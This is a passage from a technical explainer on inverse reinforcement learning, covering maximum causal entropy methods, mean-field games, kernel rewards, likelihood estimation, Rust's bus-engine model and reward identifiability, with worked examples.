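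Zhou, Bloem and Bambos (2018), in *Infinite Time Horizon Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that the problem can be turned into a convex one with either discounted or long-run average entropy. For the discounted version they gave a gradient algorithm that is "model agnostic", which they said many earlier IRL methods were not. This is possible because the loop only needs a policy and its feature totals, and a learner can estimate both from experience without knowing the transition probabilities.

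Zhou and colleagues tested three algorithms on two versions of the queuing problem. The demonstrations came from a simplified model, so these experiments test the computation, not whether the method describes real air traffic controllers.

### Large populations

Drivers choosing a route affect one another through traffic, so a single-agent MDP doesn't describe them well. A mean-field game models a very large population in which each agent responds only to the distribution m of the other agents over states. In equilibrium, each agent's policy is the best response to m, and m stays the same when everyone follows that policy.

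*Maximum Causal Entropy IRL in Mean-Field Games and GNEP Framework* extends the method to mean-field games. The observer estimates m from the data and holds it fixed, so each agent faces an ordinary MDP whose features may depend on m. The learned policy must also keep m unchanged.

This constraint makes the calculation easier. Since the visits to each state are known in advance, the causal entropy equals the Shannon entropy of the occupancy measure, up to scale and an additive constant. The dual then contains a single log-sum-exp over all states and actions, and we don't have to solve the soft Bellman equations at every step, but it has two extra multipliers for every state.

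If the dual has a minimum, gradient descent brings its value within D²/(2ηk) of that minimum after k steps, where D is the distance from the starting point to the best multipliers. The paper also proves a faster, geometric rate, but the proof assumes that the dual curves in every direction, which it never does. Adding the same constant to one of the multipliers of every state leaves the dual unchanged, so the dual is flat in that direction. Gradient descent never moves along a flat direction, so a geometric rate may still hold in the others.

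The experiments simulate malware spreading through a network. In the smaller experiment, a machine is healthy or infected, and its owner can repair it or do nothing. In equilibrium, 65% of machines are healthy, owners of infected machines always repair them, and owners of healthy machines do nothing with probability 0.61. The method recovered a value of 0.609 for this last probability.

The larger experiment has ten levels of infection. The expert does nothing at the first seven levels and always repairs at the last three. The learned policy is close to this at most levels, but it repairs with probability 0.13 at the seventh level and only 0.82 at the eighth.

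Neither experiment tests whether entropy is a good way to choose between policies, because in both, only the expert's policy satisfies the constraints. The remaining errors in the larger experiment are what we would expect from a deterministic expert, because an exact match needs infinite multipliers and the algorithm stopped at finite ones.

### Richer rewards through kernels

A weighted sum of features can only express what the features describe. The kernel version by Anahtarci and colleagues replaces hand-picked features with a measure of similarity, k(z, z′), between two situations z and z′. The reward is a weighted sum of similarities to a set of reference points zᵢ:

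r(z) = Σ αᵢ k(z, zᵢ)

This reward is non-linear in the situation but still linear in the weights αᵢ, so the gradient is again the difference between the model's totals and the expert's.

They tested it on a simulated traffic game with four levels of congestion and γ = 0.9. Drivers choose between a short main road and a longer alternative. The expert prefers the main road in light traffic and the alternative in heavy traffic. The comparison model is additive: its reward is one term for the level of congestion, plus one for the road, plus one for the population. Both models trained for 10,000 steps on exact feature totals, with 12 parameters for the kernel model and 10 for the additive one. The table shows the probability of taking the main road:

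| Traffic | Expert | Additive reward | Kernel reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| Light to medium | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Medium to heavy | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.45 |
| Heavy | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.20 |

The policy error was 0.10% for the kernel reward and 11.60% for the additive one. The kernel's near-perfect fit is unsurprising because it had a reference point for each of the eight combinations of congestion and road, which is enough to represent any reward in this game.

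The additive model's poor fit is harder to explain, because an additive reward can reproduce the expert's policy exactly with the published transition probabilities. It does so by giving the main road a bonus of 1.44 and penalising the three heavier levels of congestion by 4.0, 7.0 and 9.3 relative to light traffic. Anahtarci and colleagues argue that an additive reward cannot make drivers switch preference because it gives the main road the same bonus in every state. But drivers in the model also consider where each road leads, and the alternative offers a better way out of heavy traffic.

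The additive model's gradient was still 0.037 at the end of training, against 0.001 for the kernel model. Anahtarci and colleagues take this as a sign that no policy meets the constraints, but the expert's own policy should meet them if the targets are the expert's totals. Either training had not finished or the targets were inconsistent. There is some evidence that the targets were inconsistent, since the population they describe as stationary is not quite stationary. Under the transition table, the share of drivers in heavy traffic rises from 5% to about 8% in one step.

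The experiment therefore shows that the kernel method can fit this expert, but it doesn't rule out that an additive reward could too. Additive rewards fail in other problems. For example, if both roads led to the same traffic, an additive reward would predict the same choice at every level of congestion.

### Two readings of the expert

The algorithm can be read as assuming that the expert is soft-optimal, choosing at random in the way the model describes. The weights θ are then an estimate of the expert's reward. The algorithm can also be read as making no assumption about how the expert behaves. In that case the model is the most random policy with the same feature totals as the expert, and the weights are only the values that make those totals match.

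The mean-field papers take the second view, assuming that the expert is in an ordinary equilibrium, with no entropy bonus, and that the reward is linear in the features. Any policy with the same feature totals then earns the same reward, so the most random such policy is also an exact equilibrium. The papers contrast this with a 2023 method by Chen and colleagues, which assumes that the expert's equilibrium includes an entropy bonus. However, the expert in their own traffic example fits the first view better. In light traffic, its drivers take the main road 85% of the time, and without an entropy bonus they would split this way only if both roads were equally good.

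The difference between the two readings matters when someone uses the weights elsewhere. For the expert who always stays once and then leaves, the learned policy earns the same 2.5 as the expert, but the fitted rewards are 0 for staying and −0.29 for leaving. A planner that maximises these fitted rewards without an entropy bonus will stay forever and earn only 2 under the true rewards.

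## Maximum likelihood and the economists' version of the model

If the expert is soft-optimal, we can estimate the reward weights more directly by choosing the θ that makes the expert's recorded actions most probable. This is maximum likelihood, the standard way to fit a statistical model. For linear rewards, it is almost the same as feature matching. Economists were already fitting the same model this way in the 1980s.

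### From feature matching to likelihood

With α = 1, the soft-optimal policy gives an action the log probability Q − V, which is

log π_θ(a|s) = θ·φ(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′) − V(s)

Now weight the term at time t by γᵗ, add up the terms, and average over everything the expert might do. At each step, the expected value of the next state appears with a plus sign. At the following step, the same quantity appears with a minus sign, so the two cancel. Only the rewards and the value of the starting state remain:

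E[ Σ γᵗ log π_θ(aₜ|sₜ) ] = θ·μ_E − Σ p₀(s) V(s) = −g(θ)

The left side is the expected discounted log-likelihood of the expert's actions, and g is the dual function from feature matching, so maximising the log-likelihood is the same as minimising the dual. The gradient of the log-likelihood is μ_E − μ(π_θ), which is the direction the feature-matching algorithm follows.

We can check this in stay-or-leave with the one-feature model from the last section. At θ = 0 the model stays with probability 0.618. The expert's discounted counts are 0.580 stays and 0.710 departures, so the log-likelihood is 0.580 × log 0.618 + 0.710 × log 0.382 = −0.962. This is the negative of the dual function's value at θ = 0, which was 0.962.

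The likelihood also makes sense when the reward isn't a weighted sum of features. Gleave and Toyer show that the gradient is then the difference between the expert's and the model's discounted totals of ∇r, the derivative of the reward with respect to its parameters. A neural network can therefore replace θ·φ. The maximum entropy argument doesn't apply to such rewards, but Gleave and Toyer say the method still appears to work well in practice.

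### What discounting does to the likelihood

An ordinary likelihood multiplies the probabilities of all the actions. The version above first raises the probability of the action at time t to the power γᵗ. Gleave and Toyer call the result the discounted likelihood, and they make the same adjustment to path probabilities.

In the stay-or-leave example, the discounted likelihood is far from an ordinary probability distribution over paths. For the agent that stays with probability 0.450, it is 0.55 for leaving at once, 0.33 for staying once and then leaving, and 0.26 for staying twice and then leaving. These three values already sum to 1.14, and each of the infinitely many longer paths adds at least 0.20, so the total is infinite.

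If the expert is soft-optimal and there is plenty of data, the choice of likelihood hardly matters, because the expert's own policy maximises both. It matters a great deal when the expert doesn't fit the model. For the expert who always stays exactly once and then leaves, the ordinary likelihood counts the stay and the departure equally, so its best fit leaves with probability 1/2, which requires θ = log 2 ≈ 0.69. The discounted likelihood gives the departure half the weight of the stay, so its best fit is the feature-matching answer from the last section, θ = −0.29. A planner that maximised the fitted reward without an entropy bonus would leave at once if θ = 0.69 but stay forever if θ = −0.29.

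Papers sometimes confuse the ordinary likelihood with the discounted one. Rawat and Rust give the difference in discounted feature totals as the gradient of the ordinary likelihood. In this example that difference is zero at −0.29, but the ordinary likelihood peaks at 0.69. The formula is correct only for the discounted likelihood, or when there is no discounting.

### Luck in the data

The cancellation above relied on averages. In a single recorded episode, the next state may turn out better or worse than expected, and the discounted log-likelihood becomes

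θ·f(path) − V(s₀) − Σ γᵗ⁺¹ ( V(sₜ₊₁) − E[V(s′) | sₜ,aₜ] )

where f(path) is now the discounted total of each feature. The last sum measures luck. It averages zero over many episodes, but it is rarely zero in a finite sample. Gleave and Toyer drop it as a reasonable approximation for large datasets.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour worked out when this is exact, for tasks with a fixed number of turns and no discounting. Their name for feature matching through the dual is "min-max IRL", because it finds the reward that minimises the highest value any policy can achieve relative to the expert. With the expert's true averages, min-max IRL and maximum likelihood are equivalent. With a finite sample, this is guaranteed only if the starting state and all transitions are deterministic.

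The gambling example from the last section, in which the agent gambled four times in ten and won three of those gambles, shows how much feature matching and maximum likelihood can differ. The lucky wins kept feature matching from ever settling on weights. The likelihood depends only on the agent's choices, so the wins don't count as evidence that the agent likes winning. It is highest when the model gambles with probability 0.4, which happens whenever the two weights add up to 2 log(2/3) = −0.81. The likelihood is the same however that sum is divided between the weights for winning and losing.

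Maximising the likelihood is a harder optimisation problem. The min-max objective and the dual function are always convex in the reward, but the negative log-likelihood may not be, as Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove with a two-turn problem and a single demonstration. The agent starts in state x. Action a leads to state y, and action b leads to x or y with equal probability. On the second turn, action a earns θ_x in state x or θ_y in state y, and everything else earns nothing. The demonstrator chooses b, happens to land in y, and then chooses a. The table compares two sets of weights with their midpoint, and lower numbers mean a better fit. The likelihood column is from their proof, and subtracting the luck term gives the min-max column.

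| Weights (θ_x, θ_y) | Negative log-likelihood | Min-max objective |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 4) | 1.29 | 0.35 |
| (−1, 3), the midpoint | 1.64 | 0.28 |
| (−4, 2) | 1.48 | 0.43 |

The midpoint has a lower likelihood than either end, which couldn't happen if the negative log-likelihood were convex. A method that only moves downhill therefore isn't guaranteed to find the best fit, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour say it is unclear whether the likelihood problem can be solved efficiently when transitions are random.

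### How many demonstrations it takes

Earlier guarantees for IRL had the excess error shrinking in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of demonstrations. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour improved this to 1/n for min-max IRL with linear rewards. With high probability, once n is large enough,

(θ̂ − θ*)ᵀ H (θ̂ − θ*) ≲ d*/n

up to a factor for the confidence level and a remainder that shrinks as 1/n². Here θ̂ is the estimate, θ* is the answer that unlimited data would give, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the dual at θ*. Multiplying by H means that an error in the weights counts for more if it changes behaviour more. The number d* is an effective number of parameters. The KL divergence from the expert's distribution over paths to the model's also approaches its lowest achievable value at the rate 1/n.

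This is a rate for the squared error, so halving the error in a weight still takes four times as many demonstrations. If the stay-or-leave agent has one turn and the true weight on leaving, relative to staying, is 2, it leaves with probability 0.881. The standard error of the estimated weight is then about 0.31 after 100 demonstrations and 0.15 after 400.

The theorem assumes independent demonstrations, a fixed number of turns, no discounting, bounded features and a cap on the size of the weights, which rules out the infinite weights that feature matching can produce. It also assumes that no two sets of weights lead to the same behaviour, which excludes the gambling example with separate weights for wins and losses. It doesn't require the expert to be soft-optimal or the demonstrations to cover every state.

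A matching lower bound holds when the expert fits the model and the environment is deterministic, in which case d* is α times the number of features d. For any estimator, even one given the approximate location of the true weights, there are possible true weights near that location for which its squared error is at least a constant times αd/n with probability at least 1/2. No method can therefore improve on the 1/n rate in this setting.

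In a random environment, d* can be much larger, because the feature totals include the expert's luck. In the earlier choice between 0 for certain and an even chance of +4 or −8, suppose the only feature is the money won and its true weight is 1, so that the expert gambles with probability 0.12. The variance of the winnings is 4.71 and the curvature H is 0.42, so d* is about 11.2, even though there is only one weight to estimate. Maximum likelihood ignores the winnings and uses only how often the expert gambles, and its effective number of parameters is 1. After 1,000 demonstrations, the standard error is about 0.16 for feature matching and 0.05 for maximum likelihood.

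So in random environments the choice is between a convex objective that wastes data and one that uses data efficiently but may be hard to optimise. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour leave open whether any algorithm avoids both problems. They present only theoretical results and call for experiments.

### Copying as a special case

Behavioural cloning skips the reward and fits a policy p(a|s) directly to the recorded actions. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that when it does so by maximum likelihood, it is also a form of min-max IRL. The candidate rewards are those of the form

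r(s,a) = α log p(a|s)

On the last turn, V(s) = α log Σₐ p(a|s) = α log 1 = 0. The expected future value at the second-to-last turn is therefore zero, so V is zero there too, and the same argument applies to every earlier turn. Q is then α log p(a|s) throughout, and the soft-optimal policy is p itself. Since V is always zero, there is no luck term, and the equivalence holds for any sample and any transitions.

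The same trick works in stay-or-leave, even with discounting. Rewards of log 0.450 = −0.799 for staying and log 0.550 = −0.598 for leaving reproduce the expert's policy exactly. Rawat and Rust call this the trivial estimator. An agent with these rewards never has to look ahead, because the rewards already account for everything the expert knew about the future.

The difference between IRL and copying is therefore the restriction on which rewards to consider. IRL needs fewer demonstrations than copying when a few features explain the expert's reward but the resulting policy is complicated. Direct copying is better when the policy has a simple form that no reward in the chosen class produces.

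### Harold Zurcher's buses

Economists reached the same model, which they call dynamic discrete choice, without mentioning entropy. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026 lecture note), economics and inverse reinforcement learning worked for decades with nearly the same probabilities but completely different vocabularies.

The founding example is Rust's *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines* (1987). Harold Zurcher ran maintenance at the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin. Each month, he decided for every bus whether to keep the engine or replace it with a rebuilt one. Replacing an engine is expensive, but an old engine costs more to run and is more likely to break down with passengers on board. Rust had the odometer readings and repair records of 162 buses from December 1974 to May 1985, including 124 engine replacements. He wanted to work backwards from Zurcher's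 decisions to the costs behind them, and he called this the "inverse" problem, 13 years before Ng and Russell's paper on IRL.

If mileage were all that mattered, the best rule would be to replace every engine of a given type at the same mileage. But in the 104 buses that Rust used for estimation, Zurcher replaced engines at anywhere from 121,300 to 387,300 miles. As with the expert who stays once by accident, a model that allows no deviations would rule out any sensible set of costs.

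Rust assumed that Zurcher always made the best decision but knew things that the records didn't show. Perhaps an engine sounded bad, or the workshop was busy. The payoff of each action is r(s,a) + ε(a), where ε(a) is a shock that the decision-maker sees but the observer doesn't. New shocks arrive every month, independent of the old ones, and affect the next state only through the chosen action.

### Where the softmax comes from

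Rust gave the shocks a Gumbel distribution, for which the probability that a shock is at most x is exp(−e⁻ˣ). This distribution typically describes the largest of many random quantities. (The shocks also need an average of zero, which just means subtracting a constant, 0.577.)

The agent picks the action with the highest Q(a) + ε(a). The chance that none of these totals exceeds m is the product of the separate chances:

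Π exp(−e^(Q(a) − m)) = exp(−e^(V − m)), with V = log Σ exp(Q(a))

The highest total therefore also has a Gumbel distribution, shifted by V. Once we have centred the shocks, its average is exactly V, the soft maximum from the forward problem. The chance that action a is the winner with a total near m is proportional to

exp(Q(a)) × e⁻ᵐ exp(−e^(V − m))

Only the first factor depends on the action. Integrating over m gives each action a probability of exp(Q(a) − V), which is the soft-optimal policy. Because the shocks are new each month, the expected value of arriving in a state is V(s), and the soft Bellman equations follow. Multiplying the shocks by α gives the version with temperature α. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) likewise presents the shocks and the entropy bonus as two ways to derive the same choice rule.

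The calculation also explains the entropy bonus. The rest of the expression is the same for every action, so the winning total has the same distribution whichever action wins. Its average is V, so the average shock to a chosen action a must be V − Q(a) = −log π(a|s), which is the bonus in the maximum causal entropy objective. An action the agent rarely takes needs an unusually large shock to win, so the hidden reward it brings when chosen is large on average.

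In stay-or-leave, Q is 2.799 for staying and 3 for leaving. The agent stays whenever the shock to staying exceeds the shock to leaving by more than 0.201, which happens 45% of the time. When it stays, the shock to staying averages 0.799, and when it leaves, the shock to leaving averages 0.598. Either way, Q plus the average shock is 3.598. Over a whole episode, the discounted shocks to the chosen actions add up to 0.888 on average, which is the agent's causal entropy.

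### Estimating the costs

Rust estimated the parameters with a method he called the nested fixed point algorithm. An outer loop adjusts the costs to make Zurcher's decisions more probable. For each set of costs, an inner loop solves the soft Bellman equations. The feature-matching algorithm has the same two loops, but it maximizes the discounted likelihood instead of the ordinary one.

Plain soft value iteration converges slowly in the inner loop because Rust set the monthly discount factor to 0.9999. It would take about 69,000 sweeps to reduce the error a thousandfold. Rust instead used Newton's method, which needs only a few rounds. Rawat and Rust show that this method is the same as soft policy iteration.

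In the simplest version of the model, running costs rise in proportion to mileage, in steps of 5,000 miles. Ferrall (2023), in *Was Harold Zurcher Myopic After All?*, lists Rust's original estimates for the 104 buses next to those for a manager who considers only the current month (a discount factor of 0). Standard errors are in brackets:

| | Discount factor 0.9999 | Discount factor 0 |
|---|---|---|
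| Cost of a replacement | 9.76 (1.23) | 7.31 (0.51) |
| Rise in monthly running cost per 5,000 miles | 0.0026 (0.0006) | 0.0703 (0.0108) |
| Log-likelihood | −6055.25 | −6061.64 |

The costs are in units of the shocks. In Zurcher's records, a replacement cost $8,062 on average, so one unit in the forward-looking model is worth about $826. An engine with 200,000 miles on it then costs about $87 a month more to run than a new one, including any loss of goodwill from breakdowns.

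A manager who ignores the future would replace an engine only if this month's running cost justified it. For this short-sighted model to explain Zurcher's decisions, running costs would have to rise 27 times as fast as in the forward-looking model, and the short-sighted model still fits worse. A statistical test rejects it with a p-value of 0.0004. The evidence is weaker than this suggests, because separate tests give p-values of 0.029 for the newer bus models and 0.053 for the older ones. Ferrall found a small error in how the original data recorded mileage after a replacement, but correcting it hardly changed the results.

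The bus problem is still a standard test, for example in *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* (2025). Economists now apply such models to much larger questions. Rawat and Rust describe a study of Denmark, which has long had some of the world's highest taxes on new cars, so there is no record of how Danes behave under low ones. The study estimated drivers' preferences and used them to simulate the effects of other tax rates. It found that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on petrol could leave most Danes better off, raise more revenue and cut carbon dioxide emissions.

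### Reading values from choice frequencies

Solving the soft Bellman equations for every trial set of costs is slow. In 1993, Hotz and Miller found a way around it. Dividing the probabilities of two actions in the same state cancels V, so that with α = 1,

log( π(a|s) / π(a′|s) ) = Q(s,a) − Q(s,a′)

The observer can estimate the left side by counting how often the expert takes each action. This gives the differences in Q, which already include future value, without solving the decision problem. This step is called the Hotz–Miller inversion.

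In stay-or-leave, the expert stays 45% of the time, so Q(stay) − Q(leave) = log(0.450/0.550) = −0.201. Suppose we know that the reward for leaving is 3. Then Q(leave) = 3, because nothing comes afterwards, and V = 3 − log 0.550 = 3.598. Therefore Q(stay) = 2.799, and subtracting the discounted future, 0.5 × 3.598, leaves a reward of 1 for staying. This is the true reward, but we could recover it only because we already knew the reward for leaving. In general, the method requires a known reward for one action in each state or some other restriction, such as a reward that is linear in a few features.

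With linear rewards, the estimated choice probabilities also give the expected future total of each feature after each action. Calculating these totals requires solving one linear system per feature, plus one for the shocks. The weights can then be estimated by ordinary logistic regression.

In the Hotz–Miller method, errors in the estimated action frequencies carry over directly into the values. If the expert never takes some action in the data, that action's estimated log probability is minus infinity. Aguirregabiria and Mira reduced the problem in 2002 with nested pseudo-likelihood. It starts with the Hotz–Miller estimate, computes the policy implied by the fitted rewards, then fits the rewards again using that policy in place of the raw frequencies, and repeats. If the starting estimate is good enough, this converges to the same answer as the nested fixed point algorithm, usually in fewer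 than ten rounds.

### One objective, three shortcuts

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Choice Probabilities* (2017) brought the economists' shortcut into machine learning. Sanghvi, Usami and colleagues (2021), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Policy Estimates*, then proved how all these methods fit together. Each one maximises the likelihood of the expert's actions under a policy proportional to exp(Q). They differ only in how they assume the agent will behave after the current action when they calculate Q. For linear rewards, MCE IRL and the nested fixed point algorithm make the same assumption and have the same gradient, so they are the same method. (The proof is for tasks without discounting, with changes to the likelihood for tasks that have it.)

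Training times in two of their tests show what the shortcuts save:

| Method | Assumed future behaviour | Mountain car, 10,000 states | Objectworld, 64 × 64 grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCE IRL, nested fixed point | Soft-optimal for the current weights | 4,196 s | 10,699 s |
| Nested pseudo-likelihood | The policy from the previous round | 589 s | 341 s |
| Hotz–Miller | The expert's estimated policy | 194 s | 104 s |

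On the large grid, the Hotz–Miller method took under two minutes and MCE IRL about three hours.

The features determine whether the shortcuts reduce accuracy. In a grid world with three features (path, obstacle and goal), MCE IRL did well with only a few demonstrations, while the other two methods did badly. A few demonstrations are enough to show that the expert avoids obstacles, but not to estimate the expert's choices in every square. In the mountain car task, each state had its own feature, so MCE IRL lost this advantage. All three methods did poorly until they had about 400 demonstrations, and then did equally well. They also performed alike in Objectworld, where the reward was a neural network. Sanghvi and colleagues therefore recommend the shortcuts when data is plentiful, and MCE IRL when data is scarce but the features are informative. They tested only problems with finitely many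 states and known or estimated transitions.

### Mistakes or hidden reasons

In Rust's model, the expert never makes a mistake, and the actions look random only because the observer doesn't know the expert's reasons. Gleave and Toyer instead describe the entropy bonus as a way to treat imperfect actions as random mistakes. Both accounts lead to the same policy for every reward, so if the model is right, an observer can't distinguish them from any record of states and actions.

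Rawat and Rust prefer the explanation based on hidden reasons, and say it isn't clear why people would care about the entropy of their own policy. One possible answer they mention is Matejka and McKay's model, in which entropy measures the effort of learning about the options before choosing. That model covers a single decision, and extending it to a sequence would mean tracking what the person has learned so far.

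The hidden reasons explain better than mistakes do why the soft-optimal agent values the random choices it will make later. Valuing them makes sense if the next turn may bring a good reason to stay, but it would be odd for an agent to look forward to its own mistakes. An agent that makes mistakes without planning for them fits Ramachandran and Amir's model better. That model predicts fewer stays in stay-or-leave, so an observer who knew the rewards could test which model is closer to the truth.

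The shocks also have problems, however. In Rust's estimates, the standard deviation of each shock is about $1,060 a month, many times the $87 difference in running costs between an old engine and a new one. It is hard to believe that Zurcher had new reasons worth that much every month, unrelated to the previous month's, since an engine that sounds bad in March will probably still sound bad in April. Rawat and Rust acknowledge that the independence and Gumbel assumptions are both restrictive, and that economists accept them largely because they make the calculations feasible.

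The two accounts differ most in what they imply about how to help the expert. Suppose someone makes the stay-or-leave agent always leave at once. If its stays were mistakes, its expected reward rises by 0.290, from 2.710 to 3. If it had good reasons for staying, it can no longer act on them, and its expected payoff falls by 0.598, from 3.598 to 3.

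## Which rewards fit the same behaviour

An observer who knows a soft-optimal expert's policy exactly, as well as the transition probabilities, the discount factor γ and the temperature α, still cannot determine the reward. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) shows exactly which rewards remain possible.

### The full set of rewards

The soft-optimal policy satisfies α log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s), where Q(s,a) is the reward plus the discounted average of V over the next states. Rearranging gives

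r(s,a) = α log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′)

The observer knows everything on the right-hand side except V, and any function of the state can serve as V. For any choice of V, the formula defines a reward r. Adding the discounted average of V over next states to this reward gives Q(s,a) = α log π(a|s) + V(s). The log-sum-exp of these values is V(s) + α log Σ π(a|s), which equals V(s) because the probabilities sum to 1. The soft Bellman equations therefore hold, and they have only one solution, so π is the soft-optimal policy for r.

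In stay-or-leave, with α = 1 and a finished episode worth nothing, the formula becomes

r(stay) = log 0.450 + 0.5V

r(leave) = log 0.550 + V

Eliminating V gives the line r(leave) = 2 r(stay) + 1. The true rewards, r(stay) = 1 and r(leave) = 3, lie on this line, with V = 3.598. The rewards 0 and 1 from the earlier one-feature model also lie on it, and the logs of the action probabilities, −0.80 and −0.60, lie on it with V = 0.

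Cao and colleagues also count the unknowns. With n states and k actions, there are nk rewards to find, but the policy provides only k − 1 independent numbers per state because its probabilities sum to 1. That leaves n unknowns, one value of V for each state.

The ambiguity is larger without entropy. Always leaving is optimal whenever r(leave) ≥ 2 r(stay), which allows half of the plane, while the entropy model allows only a line. The entropy model narrows the set because the action frequencies show how much better one action is than another, not just which is best. Cao and colleagues suggest that without entropy we could assign any positive rewards to the expert's actions and zero to the others. This is too broad, since unequal rewards can make it optimal for the agent to deviate in order to reach a state with a higher reward.

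### The scale of the reward

In ordinary reinforcement learning, doubling every reward never changes the optimal policy. Gleave and Toyer point out that it makes the soft-optimal policy less random. The action frequencies therefore carry information about the size of the rewards, but only relative to α.

For a general temperature α, the rewards that fit the behaviour in stay-or-leave lie on the line r(leave) = 2 r(stay) + α. An agent with rewards of 1 and 3 at a temperature of 1 behaves exactly like one with rewards of 1 and 2.1 at a temperature of 0.1. If the observer doesn't know α, every pair with r(leave) > 2 r(stay) fits for some temperature, so the fitting rewards again fill half of the plane. An unknown temperature matters less in larger problems, because it adds only one unknown to the n we already have.

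### Potential shaping

Take two rewards from the set, with soft values V₁ and V₂, and let ψ = V₁ − V₂. Subtracting one formula from the other shows that the second reward equals the first plus the average of

γψ(s′) − ψ(s)

Adding such a term is called potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced for ordinary reinforcement learning in 1999. Over an episode, these terms cancel as the V terms do in the likelihood, leaving only −ψ(s₀). Every policy's return changes by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. The solution set therefore consists of one reward and all its shaped versions.

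Setting ψ to 2 in the start state and 0 at the end changes the rewards from 1 and 3 to 0 and 1. Staying returns the agent to the start, so the reward for staying changes by 0.5 × 2 − 2 = −1. Leaving ends the episode, so the reward for leaving changes by −2.

Gleave and Toyer prove that adding γψ(s′) − ψ(s) to the reward leaves the soft-optimal policy unchanged under any transition probabilities, provided s′ is the state that actually comes next. A recovered reward r(s,a) instead contains an average over next states in the old environment, so the policy may no longer stay the same when the transitions change. For example, if leaving took the agent back to the start, the correct shaping term for leaving would be −1, but the recovered reward would still include −2.

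*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, extends the result to continuous states and actions for tasks with a fixed number of steps. Two rewards produce the same distribution over episodes exactly when they differ by potential shaping, plus any changes to situations that the agent has zero probability of meeting. For rewards that are linear in features, some changes to the weights may not affect behaviour. The dual function is flat in these directions, which don't depend on the expert's weights.

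### The same imitation but different predictions

If nothing about the environment changes, it doesn't matter which reward we pick from the set. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) proves that the difference in value between any two policies is the same under every reward that fits. In stay-or-leave, always leaving is worth 1 more than always staying under all three sets of rewards: 3 − 2 under the true rewards, 1 − 0 under rewards of 0 and 1, and −0.60 − (−1.60) under the log probabilities.

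Now suppose that leaving returns the agent to the start, as in the example with long-run averages. Then only the immediate rewards matter, and the chance of leaving is exp(r(leave)) / (exp(r(stay)) + exp(r(leave))). The last column of the table shows the discounted reward that an agent trained on each pair would collect if the true rewards were 1 and 3.

| Rewards for stay and leave | Chance of leaving, old environment | Chance of leaving, new environment | True reward collected, new environment |
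|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | 0.55 | 0.88 | 5.52 |
| 0 and 1 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 4.92 |
| −0.80 and −0.60 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 4.20 |

All three rewards reproduce the expert's behaviour perfectly in the old environment, so no amount of data from it could show which is right. The log probabilities do worst because using them as the reward makes the policy itself the goal. The expert stayed 45% of the time partly because staying kept the reward of 3 available for later. In the new environment leaving no longer gives anything up, but the log probabilities still include that old incentive as part of the reward for staying.

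### Watching the expert somewhere else

If the observer can also watch the expert in the new environment, the ambiguity disappears. If the expert has an 88% chance of choosing to leave in that environment, then r(leave) − r(stay) = 2. The old environment gave r(leave) = 2 r(stay) + 1. Only r(stay) = 1 and r(leave) = 3 satisfy both equations.

A second discount factor can have the same effect. If γ rises from 0.5 to 0.8, an agent with rewards of 1 and 3 leaves with probability 0.09, because staying becomes much more attractive. With rewards of 0 and 1, the probability is 0.34, and with the log probabilities as rewards, it remains 0.55.

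In general, each environment has its own set of shaping terms, and two experts with the same reward leave open only the terms that belong to both sets. Constants always do. Cao and colleagues proved that the reward is identifiable up to a constant if nothing else does. (In stay-or-leave we can find even the constant, because we know that a finished episode pays nothing.) For two environments with the same discount factor, this amounts to a rank condition due to Rolland and colleagues:

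rank [ E − γP₁, E − γP₂ ] = 2|S| − 1

Here |S| is the number of states, P₁ and P₂ are the two tables of transition probabilities, with a row for each state and action, and E is a matrix that copies each state's value to all of its actions. For each environment, the columns of E − γP span the shaping terms. Both sets of columns span the constant rewards, so at least one of the 2|S| columns is redundant, and the condition requires the highest rank possible. If the discount factors differ, each block has its own γ.

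Observing the agent under a second discount factor doesn't always help identify its reward. Suppose an agent moves through its states in a fixed order whatever it does. Its choices never affect where it goes, so we can't infer from them which states it likes, even if we observe it under several discount factors.

Deadlines can also provide the missing information if the reward stays the same throughout. In stay-or-leave, the agent stays with probability 0.393 when two turns are left and 0.119 when one is left. The second probability implies that r(leave) − r(stay) = 2. With two turns left, staying is worth log(0.393/0.607) = −0.437 relative to leaving, so the discounted value of having one turn left is 2 − 0.437 = 1.563, and the undiscounted value is 3.127. Because the rewards differ by 2, the undiscounted value equals r(leave) + 0.127, so the reward for leaving is 3.

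Kim and colleagues (2021) proved results of this kind for deterministic environments, and Cao and colleagues extended them to random ones. In a deterministic environment, it is enough that the agent can stay in its starting state and can reach every other state within d moves. The observer then needs to see the policy for d + 1 turns, which is two turns in stay-or-leave. A random environment must also offer, in each state, as many actions with linearly independent transition probabilities as there are possible next states.

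### Rewards that depend only on the state

We can also narrow the set by assuming that the reward depends on where the agent is and not on what it does. A reward of this kind must give every action in a state the same r, so for any two actions a and b the solution formula requires

α log( π(a|s) / π(b|s) ) = γ Σ ( P(s′|s,a) − P(s′|s,b) ) V(s′)

Cao and colleagues proved that a state-only reward exists exactly when some V satisfies all these equations. If one exists, it is unique up to a constant exactly when the only functions of the next state whose average never depends on the action are constant functions.

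Adversarial IRL (AIRL), a 2018 method by Fu, Luo and Levine that trains a reward network against a learned policy, relies on a related condition called decomposability. Two states are linked if the agent can reach both in one step from some common state, or if a chain of such links connects them. An environment is decomposable if all its states are linked. Gleave and Toyer give the example of a grid coloured like a chessboard, where every move goes to a neighbouring square. Each move changes the colour of the agent's square, so no link connects white squares to black ones. With γ = 0.5, adding 1 to the reward of every white square and subtracting 2 from every black one would not change the agent's behaviour, since the bonus on a white square cancels the discounted penalty on the black square that follows (1 − 0.5 × 2 = 0). Adding an action that stays put links all the squares and removes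 the ambiguity.

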